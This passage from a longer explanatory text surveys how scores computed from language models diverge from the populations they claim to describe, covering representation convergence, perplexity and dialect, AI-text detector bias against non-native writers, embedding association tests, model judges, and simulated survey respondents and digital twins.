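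A search engine finds only what someone has put online, so it would return the same pages in both of B's worlds. Live tools can supply information that isn't online if they record something new. A thermometer measures today's temperature whether or not anyone has written about it, and a tool that sent a questionnaire to B's members could distinguish the two worlds. The information would then come from the people who answered, and the model would only collect and summarise it.

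### Whether models converge on reality

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) offers a more optimistic view of what models can learn from data. It proposes that as models grow and learn from more varied data, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Text and images would be two kinds of shadow, from which different models reconstruct the same world. If this is right, a large enough model might make up for some of the gaps in its corpus.

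To test the idea, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each pair, they found the 10 images nearest to its image in a vision model's representation and the 10 captions nearest to its caption in a language model's. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. More capable language models tended to agree better with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, compared with about 0.01 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 is strong or weak agreement.

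Huh and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument. Some models learn to place two observations close together when they occur together more often than chance would predict. If every event in the world corresponded to exactly one image and one text, images would occur together as often as their matching texts, so these image and text models would learn the same arrangement. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails when observations lose information, and suggest that the information the two sources share then limits how closely the models can agree. Community B is an extreme case, because its events correspond to no text at all.

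Later tests have weakened the evidence for full convergence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that common similarity measures give higher scores to larger models even when the representations are unrelated. When they estimated this effect by shuffling the pairs and corrected for it, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the overlap in which items are neighbours remained. They call this weaker claim the Aristotelian hypothesis.

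The agreement between vision and language models about neighbours is also rather coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev et al., 2026) searched for the 10 nearest neighbours among 15 million items instead of 1,024, and the agreement score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models of the same type still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in collections that large. In a small collection, a photograph of a car has few close matches, so both models pick other cars. In a large one, the vision model may pick a car in the same pose while the language model picks a caption about the same make. Agreement stayed stable when the researchers counted the nearest 1 per cent of the collection as neighbours.

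*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that both criticisms depend partly on how the researchers measured agreement. Gröger and colleagues' correction can remove convergence because of how it treats the best-matching layers of two models. Koepke and colleagues kept the number of neighbours fixed while the collection grew, which at least partly explains the drop they found. The paper concludes that convergence in overall structure remains an open question.

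Even if models clearly converge, the cause could be shared training data. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that GPT, Llama, PaLM and several other model families all trained on parts of Common Crawl. Similar designs may also contribute. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with random parameters were more alike than trained ones, but *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026), using a different measure, found almost no similarity between untrained models. The latter paper supports the hypothesis but acknowledges that nobody has fully separated the effects of shared data from those of a shared world.

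Models of molecules and materials are a useful comparison because the laws of physics are the same for every dataset. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) compared nearly sixty such models and found substantial agreement about small molecules. Even so, the models clustered by training dataset on familiar kinds of matter and by model design on unfamiliar kinds. The choice of dataset is therefore likely to matter at least as much for customs and opinions, which differ from place to place, as it does in chemistry.

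Agreement between text and image models is still some evidence of contact with the world. A photograph of a car depends on the car, not on what anyone writes about it, so a language model that groups cars as a vision model does has learned something true from text. But the photographs and captions come from the same web, and many of the same people supplied both. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) therefore suggests a more modest reading, that models converge on the statistics of whatever generates their observations. If B's members had posted neither text nor photographs, a language model and a vision model could agree perfectly despite having learned nothing about B. Huh and colleagues themselves expect larger models' biases to "more accurately reflect the data's biases" rather than disappear.

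## What a score computed from a language model measures

Researchers and companies often turn a model's outputs into a number, such as the share of "yes" answers, the improbability of an essay or a grade for a job application. Anyone who takes that number to describe people needs to know how far it is from the same quantity in the target population. Call the score M. Then

M(output) − M(population) = [M(output) − M(base model)] + [M(base model) − M(corpus)] + [M(corpus) − M(population)]

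The intermediate terms cancel, so the equation holds for any score a researcher could calculate at all four points. The first bracket is the *output gap*, which comes from post-training, the prompt and sampling. The second is the *training gap*, the difference between a base model and its training text. The third is the *corpus gap*, which depends on who wrote the text and which pages developers kept.

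In the example of communities A and B, half the population says yes. The rate is 74 per cent in the corpus, 74 per cent in a perfectly trained base model and 89 per cent in the model's outputs at a temperature of 0.5. The error is therefore

0.15 + 0 + 0.24 = 0.39

Gaps can also cancel each other out. If raters slightly preferred "no", preference training could bring the rate of "yes" down to 50 per cent. The output gap would then be −0.24 and the total error zero, but the error could return if the developer trained the model with different raters. A score may therefore match one survey only because the gaps happened to cancel.

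Which gaps matter depends on what the score is meant to measure. For someone studying the corpus, the gap between the corpus and the population doesn't matter, and the base model's 74 per cent is exactly right, even if it is a poor estimate for the population.

Measuring each gap separately requires a base model, its training corpus and a survey. Most commercial developers release neither the base model nor the corpus, so outsiders can usually measure only the combined gap.

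### Probability as a measure of normal language

Pretraining penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to each token. The same quantity can score a finished text, and researchers then call it *surprisal*. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal in bits per token. A text that averages 3 bits per token has a perplexity of 8, the same as if each token had been one of eight to which the model assigned equal probability.

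People use these numbers to measure different things. Developers filter web pages by perplexity, and *Classist Tools* (2024) uses it to measure linguistic acceptability. Dhingra describes using it to measure human-like texture in creative writing, together with "burstiness", the tendency of patterns to cluster within a text. Low perplexity is good in a test of acceptability but bad in a test of originality, although in both cases the score only measures how closely the text fits patterns the model has learned.

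Psycholinguists use surprisal to predict how long readers will spend on a word. Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler found in 2023 that surprisals from larger models predicted reading times less well than those from smaller ones, even though the larger models fit their training data more closely. For instance, the larger models underestimated the time readers spent on names, probably because they had memorised more of their training text than any reader has.

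Dialects that are rare in a corpus have high surprisal even when they are common among people. Suppose that only members of B use a certain construction, and that they use it in one out of ten places where it would fit. For a reader who knows only B's writing, the construction has a probability of 10 per cent and a surprisal of 3.3 bits. Across the whole population, half of which belongs to B, the probability is 5 per cent, or 4.3 bits. In the corpus, where B wrote a tenth of the text, it is 1 per cent, or 6.6 bits. The surprisal is therefore 2.3 bits higher in the corpus than in the population, which is the base-2 logarithm of B's share of the people divided by its share of the text.

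The construction is also a cue that B wrote the text. A perfect model would use this cue immediately and assign only 3.3 bits to the next such construction, so most of the penalty would come at the start of a text. Real models adapt less completely, and short texts contain little for them to adapt to.

Measured perplexities are consistent with this reasoning. *Classist Tools* calculated them for dialogue from British and American shows. The raw differences between social classes were small, but after accounting for race and region, perplexity was higher for dialogue from speakers of lower social class. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024) compared reasoning problems in standard English with versions that people had rewritten in African American Vernacular English. All three models tested had higher perplexity on the rewritten versions.

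Adding typing errors to the standard versions also raised their perplexity, but even the most extreme errors reduced the models' accuracy less than the dialect did. Unfamiliar wording therefore does not fully explain the loss of accuracy, and perplexity is an unreliable guide to how well a model will handle a dialect.

Raw perplexities also depend on the subject of a text, so comparing one group's writing with another's can mislead. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) avoids this by pairing each text with a version in Standard American English that has the same meaning and dividing one perplexity by the other. Even these ratios vary a lot with the material. Dropping each character with a probability of 15 per cent multiplied the perplexity by about 12.5 in one set of texts and 2.1 in another.

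*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) proposes a test to distinguish a model that assigns a dialect low probability because it is rare from one that fails to follow it. The test splits matched dialect and standard English texts in two and calculates the perplexity of each second half after each first half. After a dialect opening, a model that followed the dialect would have lower perplexity on a dialect continuation than on a standard one, however rare the dialect was in its training corpus.

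### AI-text detectors

An AI-text detector estimates whether a model wrote a text. The simplest detectors flag text with low perplexity, since models tend to generate text to which they assign high probability. These detectors can wrongly flag writing by people with a small English vocabulary, because its perplexity can also be low. A perplexity filter affects a different group, dialect speakers, because their writing has high perplexity.

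*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven popular detectors on 91 human-written essays from a Chinese educational forum. The essays were written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61 per cent of them as AI-generated, compared with about 5 per cent of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. All seven detectors flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, which had significantly lower perplexity than the rest.

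The researchers then used ChatGPT to simplify the vocabulary of the American essays, and the share flagged rose to 57 per cent. That result is ambiguous, because ChatGPT had partly written the simplified essays. But when they used ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged fewer of them, so vocabulary did matter. The comparison between the two groups is weaker evidence, because language learners wrote the TOEFL essays for an exam, while the American essays were schoolwork by 13-year-olds. Most of the detectors also relied on GPT-2, which was already old in 2023.

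Later tests found that the effect depends on the detector and the language. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) compared native and non-native writers of Czech and retested the English essays. The table gives the average surprisal per token (in the study's units) and the share of essays that Plagramme, a commercial detector, wrongly flagged.

| Essays | Surprisal, native | Surprisal, non-native | Flagged, native | Flagged, non-native |
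|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech, pupils and intermediate learners | 3.19 | 3.48 | 1% | 2% |
| Czech, older pupils and proficient learners | 2.85 | 2.97 | 3.5% | 0% |
| English, from the 2023 study | 2.99 | 2.50 | 0% | 23.1% |

In Czech, the learners' essays were less predictable than the native speakers'. According to Al Ali and colleagues, a limited vocabulary lowers surprisal, but grammatical and spelling errors raise it. They say errors have the larger effect in Czech because its words have many endings to get wrong. The result for advanced writers is based on only 29 essays per group and could be due to chance.

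The newer detector still flagged nearly a quarter of the TOEFL essays. However, its scores for the English essays had almost no correlation with surprisal, so low perplexity no longer explains the errors. Something else about the TOEFL essays must explain them, perhaps stock phrases from exam preparation.

One of the detectors that Al Ali and colleagues built had apparently learned to associate an irrelevant cue, the invisible non-breaking space, with human writing. The native pupils' files contained these characters, and the detector wrongly flagged only 28 per cent of their essays, compared with 48 per cent of the intermediate learners', which looked like a bias against learners. When the researchers replaced the non-breaking spaces with ordinary ones, the rate for native pupils rose to 58 per cent.

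Detectors' results vary even more on academic papers. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 detectors on manuscripts that non-native authors had sent to Wordvice, an editing company where one of the researchers works. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, which were almost certainly written by humans, one detector flagged none and another flagged all of them. The four detectors that used simple statistics based on token probabilities flagged at least 99.8 per cent.

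The study does not show that those four discriminate against non-native writers, because it included no papers by native writers, and the detectors might have flagged those as well. It is valuable because Park and colleagues also had a version of each manuscript corrected by a native-speaking editor, with the same author and content. Editing reduced the share flagged by one detector, MAGE, from 16.7 to 7.6 per cent, but raised the share flagged by another, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25.2 to 31.6 per cent. The two opposing effects in Czech suggest a reason, since an editor both removes errors and varies the vocabulary. If the detectors had measured only who wrote the text, editing would hardly have changed their results.

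Some commercial detectors now make very few such errors. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on essays from 7,462 applications to an American master's programme. It flagged virtually none of the essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT. They found no evidence that false flags were more common for international applicants or those who had taken an English test. These applicants probably wrote better English than the average language learner, and their essays were 250 to 500 words long.

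Text length may also matter. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detection company Turnitin reported that its own detector showed a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts of under 300 words. The paper also raises the possibility of a similar bias against autistic writers, but the evidence so far is anecdotal.

Detectors can also miss machine-written text, which matters when researchers use them to estimate how much of the web it makes up. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested two detectors on machine-written non-English text. An open detector caught 36 per cent of it and the commercial Pangram 4 caught 71 per cent. If machines had written 30 per cent of the pages in some language, the first would flag about 11 per cent of all pages and the second about 21 per cent, not counting false alarms.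 Someone comparing the raw figures across languages could mistake a detector's weakness in one language for a smaller share of machine-written text.

### Embeddings as a record of associations

Researchers can take advantage of embeddings' dependence on the corpus. An embedding model places words that occur in similar contexts close together, so distances between words reflect associations in the text. Researchers usually measure closeness by the cosine of the angle between two words' vectors.

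Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan built a test on this in 2017, modelled on a psychological test that times how quickly people pair words. For a word w and two lists of words, A and B, they calculated

s(w) = (average cosine between w and the words in A) − (average cosine between w and the words in B)

If "nurse" had an average cosine similarity of 0.40 with female words and 0.30 with male words (invented figures), its score would be the difference, 0.10. "Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases" (2017) used similar scores to study embeddings trained on Common Crawl. It reported that flower names were closer to pleasant words than insect names were, and that European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were. Psychologists had already found the same associations in people using the Implicit Association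 Test.

They also compared the gender scores of 50 occupations with the percentage of women in each, according to American labour statistics. The correlation was 0.90, so the scores put the occupations in roughly the same order as the statistics. But the scores can't be read as percentages, because the correlation would still be 0.90 if the text exaggerated every difference between men's and women's jobs by the same factor.

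In 2018, Nikhil Garg, Londa Schiebinger and colleagues extended the idea to history by using embeddings trained separately on text from each decade of the twentieth century. Changes in how closely women were associated with occupations followed changes in women's share of those jobs in the US census. The adjectives most associated with Asian surnames also changed, from words such as "barbaric" in the 1910s to "passive" and similar words in the 1990s.

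This method depends on a corpus limited to one decade, which would be a serious fault in an assistant. It involves no post-training or sampling, so the output gap is zero. The corpus gap is also zero if the claim is about what authors published in the 1910s, but not if it is about the attitudes of Americans in the 1910s, few of whom published anything. Researchers can check the scores for occupations against census data, but no representative survey from 1910 exists for checking the scores for adjectives.

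Reporting bias also affects these measures. Writers mention gender most when it is unexpected. Because most nurses are women, writers use the phrase "male nurse", which moves "nurse" towards the male words. The score can also change with the word lists that analysts choose.

Newer embedding models are harder to use in this way. Developers train them on many sources from many years and often train them further to recognise texts with similar meanings. A researcher who used one to compare novels from 1920 would measure them partly by the associations of the 2020s.

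### Models as judges

A *model judge* is a language model that grades or ranks texts, speech or answers. A reward model is a judge that developers train on human ratings to supply the reward in preference training. Researchers use judges in place of human graders because they cost little and are consistent. Several of the studies described earlier relied on model judges.

*Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang and colleagues, tested how well automated judges agree with people when a question has many good answers. The researchers collected 31,250 human judgements on responses to 50 open-ended requests. Of these, 18,750 rated a single response from 1 to 5, and 12,500 compared two responses. Twenty-five people judged each item, compared with about three in a typical dataset, so the researchers could measure how much people disagreed as well as their average judgement.

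They compared the human averages with scores from 56 language models (based on perplexity), six reward models and four model judges. All three kinds of score correlated less well with the human averages when the responses were of similar quality or when the raters disagreed.

Some of the first result follows from arithmetic. Suppose a judge's score equals the human average plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the human averages have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is 0.89. Among responses of similar quality, the averages might have a standard deviation of only 0.3, and the correlation would drop to 0.51 even though the judge is just as accurate. The fairest comparison would be with a human rater, whose correlation with the average of the other raters would also fall.

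These errors still matter because training uses reward models to score such responses. If people like two answers equally but a reward model scores one of them 0.2 higher, preference training with β at 0.1 takes an assistant that gave each answer half the time and makes it give the higher-scored one 88 per cent of the time.

The result about disagreement also makes it unclear what the judge should match. If half the raters give a poem 5 and half give it 1, a judge that gives it 3 matches the average but no individual rater's score. A single grade cannot show this split, however accurate it is.

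Judges may also respond to who seems to have written a text. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) found that every model tested was more likely to classify writers of African American English as having a low IQ than writers of Standard American English. The models seem to have learned something about the dialect's speakers, or about how others write of them, rather than simply marking down unfamiliar text. Text with added noise was far less familiar to the models than the dialect, with an average perplexity of 882 compared with 339, but it evoked weaker stereotypes. Correcting for perplexity would therefore not remove this bias.

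Comparing only these two varieties leaves open whether models respond to race or to prestige. The computer scientists Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji therefore added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, according to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026). They wrote 260 groups of sentences with the same meaning in all four varieties and had ten open-weight models judge the writers as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates. The models used adjectives such as "trustworthy" or "shady" in their judgements, and the researchers found that they associated different dialects with different stereotypes.

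Orji argues that with meaning held constant, any difference must come from the dialect. This is correct but incomplete, because the dialect versions also differ in how familiar their wording is to a model. A noisy version of the standard sentences would help separate the effect of dialect from that of unfamiliar wording, as it did in the 2024 study.

Models that take speech as input can respond to accents as well as wording. *VIBE* (2026) tested such models on recordings of 24 people with different first languages. On its measure of accent bias, the models averaged 8.25 when giving advice but 1.97 when reviewing a candidate. A company that tested a model only on reviewing candidates would therefore underestimate the accent bias it shows when giving advice. The ranking of models by bias was similar with a second set of recordings (rank correlation 0.76).

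Human ratings, the usual standard for judges, are also biased. *CodecMOS-Accent* (2026) asked listeners to rate English speech in various accents. Listeners gave speakers who shared their accent higher scores when rating how similar two voices or accents sounded. Their ratings of naturalness showed the same bias when the test included synthetic speech, but not for real recordings. A judge trained mainly on American listeners' ratings of synthetic voices would probably learn American preferences, and its naturalness scores would reflect them.

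Isley and colleagues, for example, fitted a judge of admissions essays to the ratings of five admissions officers. A language model scored each essay on seven qualities, from grammar to commitment to public service. The officers rated up to 100 essays each, and the researchers chose the weights for the seven scores that best predicted those ratings. The combined score correlated at 0.70 with the officers' ratings, so it accounts for about half of their variation.

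This is a reasonable way to estimate what these officers would think of thousands of essays they had no time to rate, but it is a less certain measure of good writing. The officers gave lower ratings to essays they suspected of being AI-generated, and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the essays' measured quality and for whether AI had actually written them. A score fitted to these ratings may partly reflect that suspicion.

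### Averaging several models

A common response to a biased judge is to use several and average their scores. This works for errors that differ from model to model. If each of k models has an error with standard deviation σ, and any two models' errors have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the average's error is

σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

As k grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the first doesn't change. The table shows the typical error of the average when each model has a typical error of 10 points (all figures are invented).

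| Number of models | Unrelated errors (ρ = 0) | Shared errors (ρ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 8.0 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 7.8 |

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the average of a hundred models is less accurate than the average of two models with unrelated errors, which would have an error of 7.1. Averaging does not reduce a constant bias at all. If ten models learn from the same corpus and each gives "yes" 74 per cent of the time, their average is also 74 per cent, and the 24-point corpus gap remains.

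Language models are likely to share errors, since many train on Common Crawl and give similar answers to open-ended requests. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may add little diversity if their training overlaps. Agreement between model judges is also poor evidence that they are right, because judges with the same bias will agree even when they are wrong.

When employers share an algorithm, its errors can cause all of them to reject the same person. Suppose that four employers each reject half of their applicants. If their decisions are independent, someone who applies to all four has a 6 per cent chance of four rejections, but if all four use the same algorithm in the same way, the chance is 50 per cent. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues studied 4 million real applications to 156 employers that used one vendor's algorithms. The share of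 applicants rejected everywhere they applied was significantly higher than independent decisions would produce. These algorithms were not language models, but the same arithmetic applies to any system that many organisations use to make judgements.

### Checks before using a score

A user should first write down the target population and the quantity they want to measure. For example, a researcher can measure "the average rating that this programme's admissions officers would give" on a sample, whereas "the quality of these essays" is too vague to check. The target also determines which gaps matter, so a historian of publishing can ignore the corpus gap while a historian of public opinion has to account for it.

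The next check is to compare the score with human labels separately for each group, because a pooled figure can hide a disadvantage to one of them. Earlier work that combined all of a vendor's data had found little adverse impact, the legal term for selection rates that put a group at a substantial disadvantage. When Bommasani and colleagues looked at each position separately, they found that 26 per cent of Black applicants' applications went to positions where the algorithm had an adverse impact on Black applicants. The labels should also come from several groups, or the comparison will only show whether the score matches one group's taste.

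For some questions, there is better evidence than opinion. Essays written before ChatGPT's release are almost certainly human, so flagging one as AI-written is almost certainly an error. Comparing the scores of two texts that differ in one respect, such as a manuscript before and after editing, can show whether the score responds to something it should ignore. Trivial changes are worth including, as the case of the non-breaking spaces shows.

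A score also needs a human baseline from people who did the same task with the same material. Zhao and colleagues calculated how positive three models' descriptions of British and Irish photographs were and got averages from 0.82 to 0.98. Volunteers' descriptions of the same photographs averaged 0.39. This baseline is imperfect, but it shows that much of the positivity came from the models. Without it, an urban planner might have attributed the high scores to the streets.

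Once these checks have measured the errors, a user can sometimes correct for them. Suppose a detector flags a share o of pages, catches a share s of machine-written pages and wrongly flags a share f of human ones. The true share of machine-written pages is

t = (o − f) / (s − f)

If a detector flags 20 per cent of pages, and it catches 36 per cent of machine text and wrongly flags 8 per cent of human text, the true share of machine-written pages is (20 − 8)/(36 − 8), or about 43 per cent. This correction requires error rates measured on the same kind of text, because a detector's rates for English news may be wrong for Czech essays. It also works only for totals, so a university that knows its detector wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest essays can estimate how many of its students used AI, but can't tell which of the flagged students did.

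## Model answers in place of survey respondents

Surveys are slow and expensive, so some researchers and companies now ask language models instead. A *simulated respondent* is a language model that answers a survey in the role of a described person. The researcher writes a short description ("I am a 45-year-old woman from Ohio…"), adds the question, records the answer and repeats this with a new description for each person in the sample.

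How closely a model's answers must match people's answers depends on what the answers are used for. In estimating a national percentage, errors about different kinds of people can cancel out. Comparing groups requires an accurate average for each group, and planning an experiment requires the right amount of variation between people. Replacing some of the interviews in a study requires the model to predict which people will answer differently from the rest. Most simulations do better on national percentages than on anything else.

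### From a description to an answer

The method became popular through Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), who called it "silicon sampling" in *Out of One, Many*. They proposed it as a way round the skew in a training corpus. In the mixture formula, the rate of "yes" is

P(yes) = Σ P(yes | b) P(b)

where P(b) is the weight of each kind of person b. Silicon sampling replaces the weights from the corpus with the shares in a representative survey, and uses the model only for P(yes | b), the answers of each kind of person.

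In the example of communities A and B, describing equal numbers of members of A and B to the model would lower the rate of "yes" from the default 74 per cent to the correct 50. But this works only if the model answers accurately for each community. Suppose it relies partly on A's descriptions of B and says yes 40 per cent of the time when it answers as a member of B. The estimate is then 60 per cent, and weighting the communities to match the population will not correct it.

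### The case for simulated respondents

Argyle and colleagues tested the method on GPT-3, a base model. For each participant in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey, they wrote a first-person description that included race, gender, age, ideology and party. They then measured how likely GPT-3 was to complete "In 2016, I voted for" with each candidate's name.

| Election | Republican share of the two-party vote, survey participants | GPT-3 |
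|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% |
| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% |
| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% |

In 85 to 89 per cent of cases, GPT-3 chose the same candidate as the person described to it, even in 2020, although its training data ended in 2019. The descriptions included the person's party, which makes this accuracy less impressive. GPT-3 was right about 97 per cent of strong partisans but only 74 to 82 per cent of weak ones. Among independents who leaned towards neither party, it was right 53 per cent of the time in 2020, barely better than chance.

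In a second, open-ended test, GPT-3 and people each listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans, and 2,873 evaluators judged the lists without knowing who had written them. The evaluators thought people had written 61.7 per cent of the human lists and 61.2 per cent of GPT-3's. The GPT-3 lists cost $29 to produce. Argyle and colleagues suggested using such samples to test questions and hypotheses before paying for human participants. In a later paper, *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025), they stress that researchers need to validate a model's output before drawing conclusions about people from it.

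A longer description can help a great deal. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours about their lives and opinions, and they also completed surveys, economic games and experiments. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 receives information about one participant and answers as that person. The table shows how often its answers matched the participant's on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a standard American survey of attitudes. The information it received never included the participant's answer to the question it was predicting.

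| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic description | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Given only a demographic description, one of the strongest models of 2026 was about one point more accurate than a rule that gives everybody the same answer. Given the interview and survey answers, it closed about two thirds of the gap between that rule's accuracy and people's consistency in repeating their own answers. Many studies report accuracy as a fraction of this consistency, which makes weak results look strong. On that measure, the rule would score 59.3/79.5, or 75 per cent, even though it ignores all differences between people.

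Interviews do not help with everything. In the economic games, which involved real money, no version of the simulation predicted people's choices better than the sample average did. Part of the success in predicting attitudes comes from looking up what someone has already said. The interviews contain the answer to about one survey question in ten, and for about four in ten they give the model a basis for inferring it. For example, if someone mentions being a full-time student, the model can infer that they probably don't have a supervisor at work.

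The model in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* learned from published statistics and is cheaper because it needs no interviews. Error here is the share of answers that would have to change for the predicted percentages to match the real ones. On questions left out of training, the model's error was 4.5 per cent, compared with 5.1 for a statistical model based on demographics and 5.6 for assuming every group answers like its country as a whole. In another test, on new questions, Claude Opus 5.5 had an error of 3.3 per cent, compared with 4.7 for the specialised model.

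### Accurate averages and too little variety

A language model's average survey answer can be close to people's even when its individual answers vary too little. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) cites Bisbee and colleagues (2024) for this finding. Bisbee and colleagues gave ChatGPT descriptions of 7,530 participants in an American election survey and had it rate groups such as Muslims, conservatives and immigrants from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). All its averages were within one standard deviation of the human ones, which is a loose test, but its ratings varied much less than people's.

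ChatGPT was worse at reproducing the relationships between ratings and personal characteristics such as age, race, income and party. Bisbee and colleagues estimated each relationship once from the human data and once from ChatGPT's. The two estimates differed significantly in 48 per cent of cases, and in about a third of those they had opposite signs. The same prompt also gave different ratings in July 2023 than in April, after OpenAI had updated the model.

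Park and colleagues found similar distortions with a much newer model. When Claude Opus 5.5 had only demographic descriptions of people, the standard deviation of its answers was 70 per cent of the human one. Interviews and survey answers raised this to 87 per cent. The simulations also tied attitudes too closely to political ideology. The average correlation between the two was 0.26 among participants, but 0.57 in simulations using demographic descriptions and 0.38 in those using the fuller descriptions.

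Simulated answers that vary too little can mislead researchers planning an experiment, who choose the number of participants based on the expected size of the effect relative to the variation between people. The number needed is roughly proportional to one over the square of this ratio. For five published experiments, simulations based on demographics overstated the ratio by a median factor of 8.2, so a researcher who relied on them could recruit about 1/67 of the participants needed. With interviews and survey answers, the factor was 4.9, which would still lead to recruiting only about 1/24 of the participants needed. However, the simulations ranked the five effects in nearly the right order, which could help researchers decide which experiment to run first.

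Commercial polls need accurate results for subgroups as well as for the whole population. FlowingData's *real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) cites a test by the pollster G. Elliott Morris and Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the result. The models' estimates of approval of President Trump and voting intentions differed from the true figures by 4 to 23 points. The average error for the main demographic groups was about 8 points, but errors reached 15 points for Black respondents on disapproval of Trump and 30 for Pacific Islanders.

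Some of the error for very small groups may come from the human survey. If it included only 20 people from a group, a percentage for that group would have a standard error of up to 11 points. But small group sizes can't explain the errors in the national totals. For a later Verasight test, reported in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, Morris and Leff invited other researchers to submit questions and put them to 2,000 American adults and a matching simulated sample. The simulation failed to reproduce people's answers on both political and non-political topics.

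Researchers who do not sell surveys have reported similar problems. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, compared 18 models with a large American election study. Performance varied substantially between models, and the simulations were weak on subgroups and very sensitive to the wording of the prompt. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to simulate a rarely studied national population outside the United States, and compared a fast and a slow method of generating the sample. The fast method was at least as accurate, but the results of both differed meaningfully from the human samples.

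### Groups as outsiders describe them

Under the mixture formula, a model told to answer as a member of a group may imitate outsiders' descriptions of that group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested for this in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States and covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered open-ended questions as themselves, while others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers then asked four models to answer as members of each group and checked which set of human answers the models' answers resembled more.

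One question was what it is like to be a member of the group in American society. Four models and six measures of similarity gave 24 comparisons for each identity. When the models answered as a white person, their answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 23 comparisons. The same was true in 18 comparisons for a person with impaired vision and 16 for a non-binary person. White Americans seldom mention their own race, so text that calls someone white may often come from other people. On political questions, the models' answers as women and as members of Generation Z were also closer to the imitations in more than half of the comparisons. The effect disappeared in more constrained tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive.

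Asked to imitate a person with impaired vision answering a question about immigration, GPT-4 wrote in one answer about being unable to see images of crowds at the border. A person with impaired vision who had an opinion on border policy would probably discuss the policy rather than their eyesight.

Using a typical name instead of a label in the prompt often helped. With a name common among Black Americans instead of "Black man" or "Black woman", most of the models' answers moved closer to what Black participants had written. This fits the mixture formula, because a name often appears next to text that its owner wrote. The method doesn't work for identities that a name doesn't reveal, such as disability.

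All four models also gave more similar answers than real members of each group did, on nearly every measure of variety. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically covered only about three of five possible positions. When the temperature was raised to 1.4, GPT-4 became incoherent, and its answers were still less varied in meaning than people's.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson attribute this flattening to cross-entropy, which they say rewards a model for producing the most likely text. This explanation is doubtful, since cross-entropy is lowest when a model reproduces every answer at its true frequency. A more likely cause is instruction tuning, which all four models had been through. They predict that newer models will have the same problem, but if post-training is responsible, developers could reduce the flattening without changing pretraining. The models' reliance on outsiders'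 descriptions comes from the training text and would be harder to remove.

### Digital twins

A *digital twin* is a simulation of one real person, built from that person's own answers to predict how they would answer new questions. The simulations that Park and colleagues built from interviews are digital twins. Another large collection, Twin-2K-500, uses the answers of 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions, asked in four rounds. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), the twins in Twin-2K-500 are about 72 per cent accurate, which is 88 per cent of the rate at which people give the same answers as they did before.

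Other tests suggest that most of this accuracy comes from predicting how people in general answer. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) scored twins by how close their answers came to the person's, where 1 is a perfect match. Twins with a full personal history scored 0.748 and twins with only demographic facts scored 0.746, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Random answers scored 0.629. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found the same problem with personality tests. The models' average errors were low, but many of their predictions stayed close to typical scores whatever the person had written, though GPT-4 was a partial exception.

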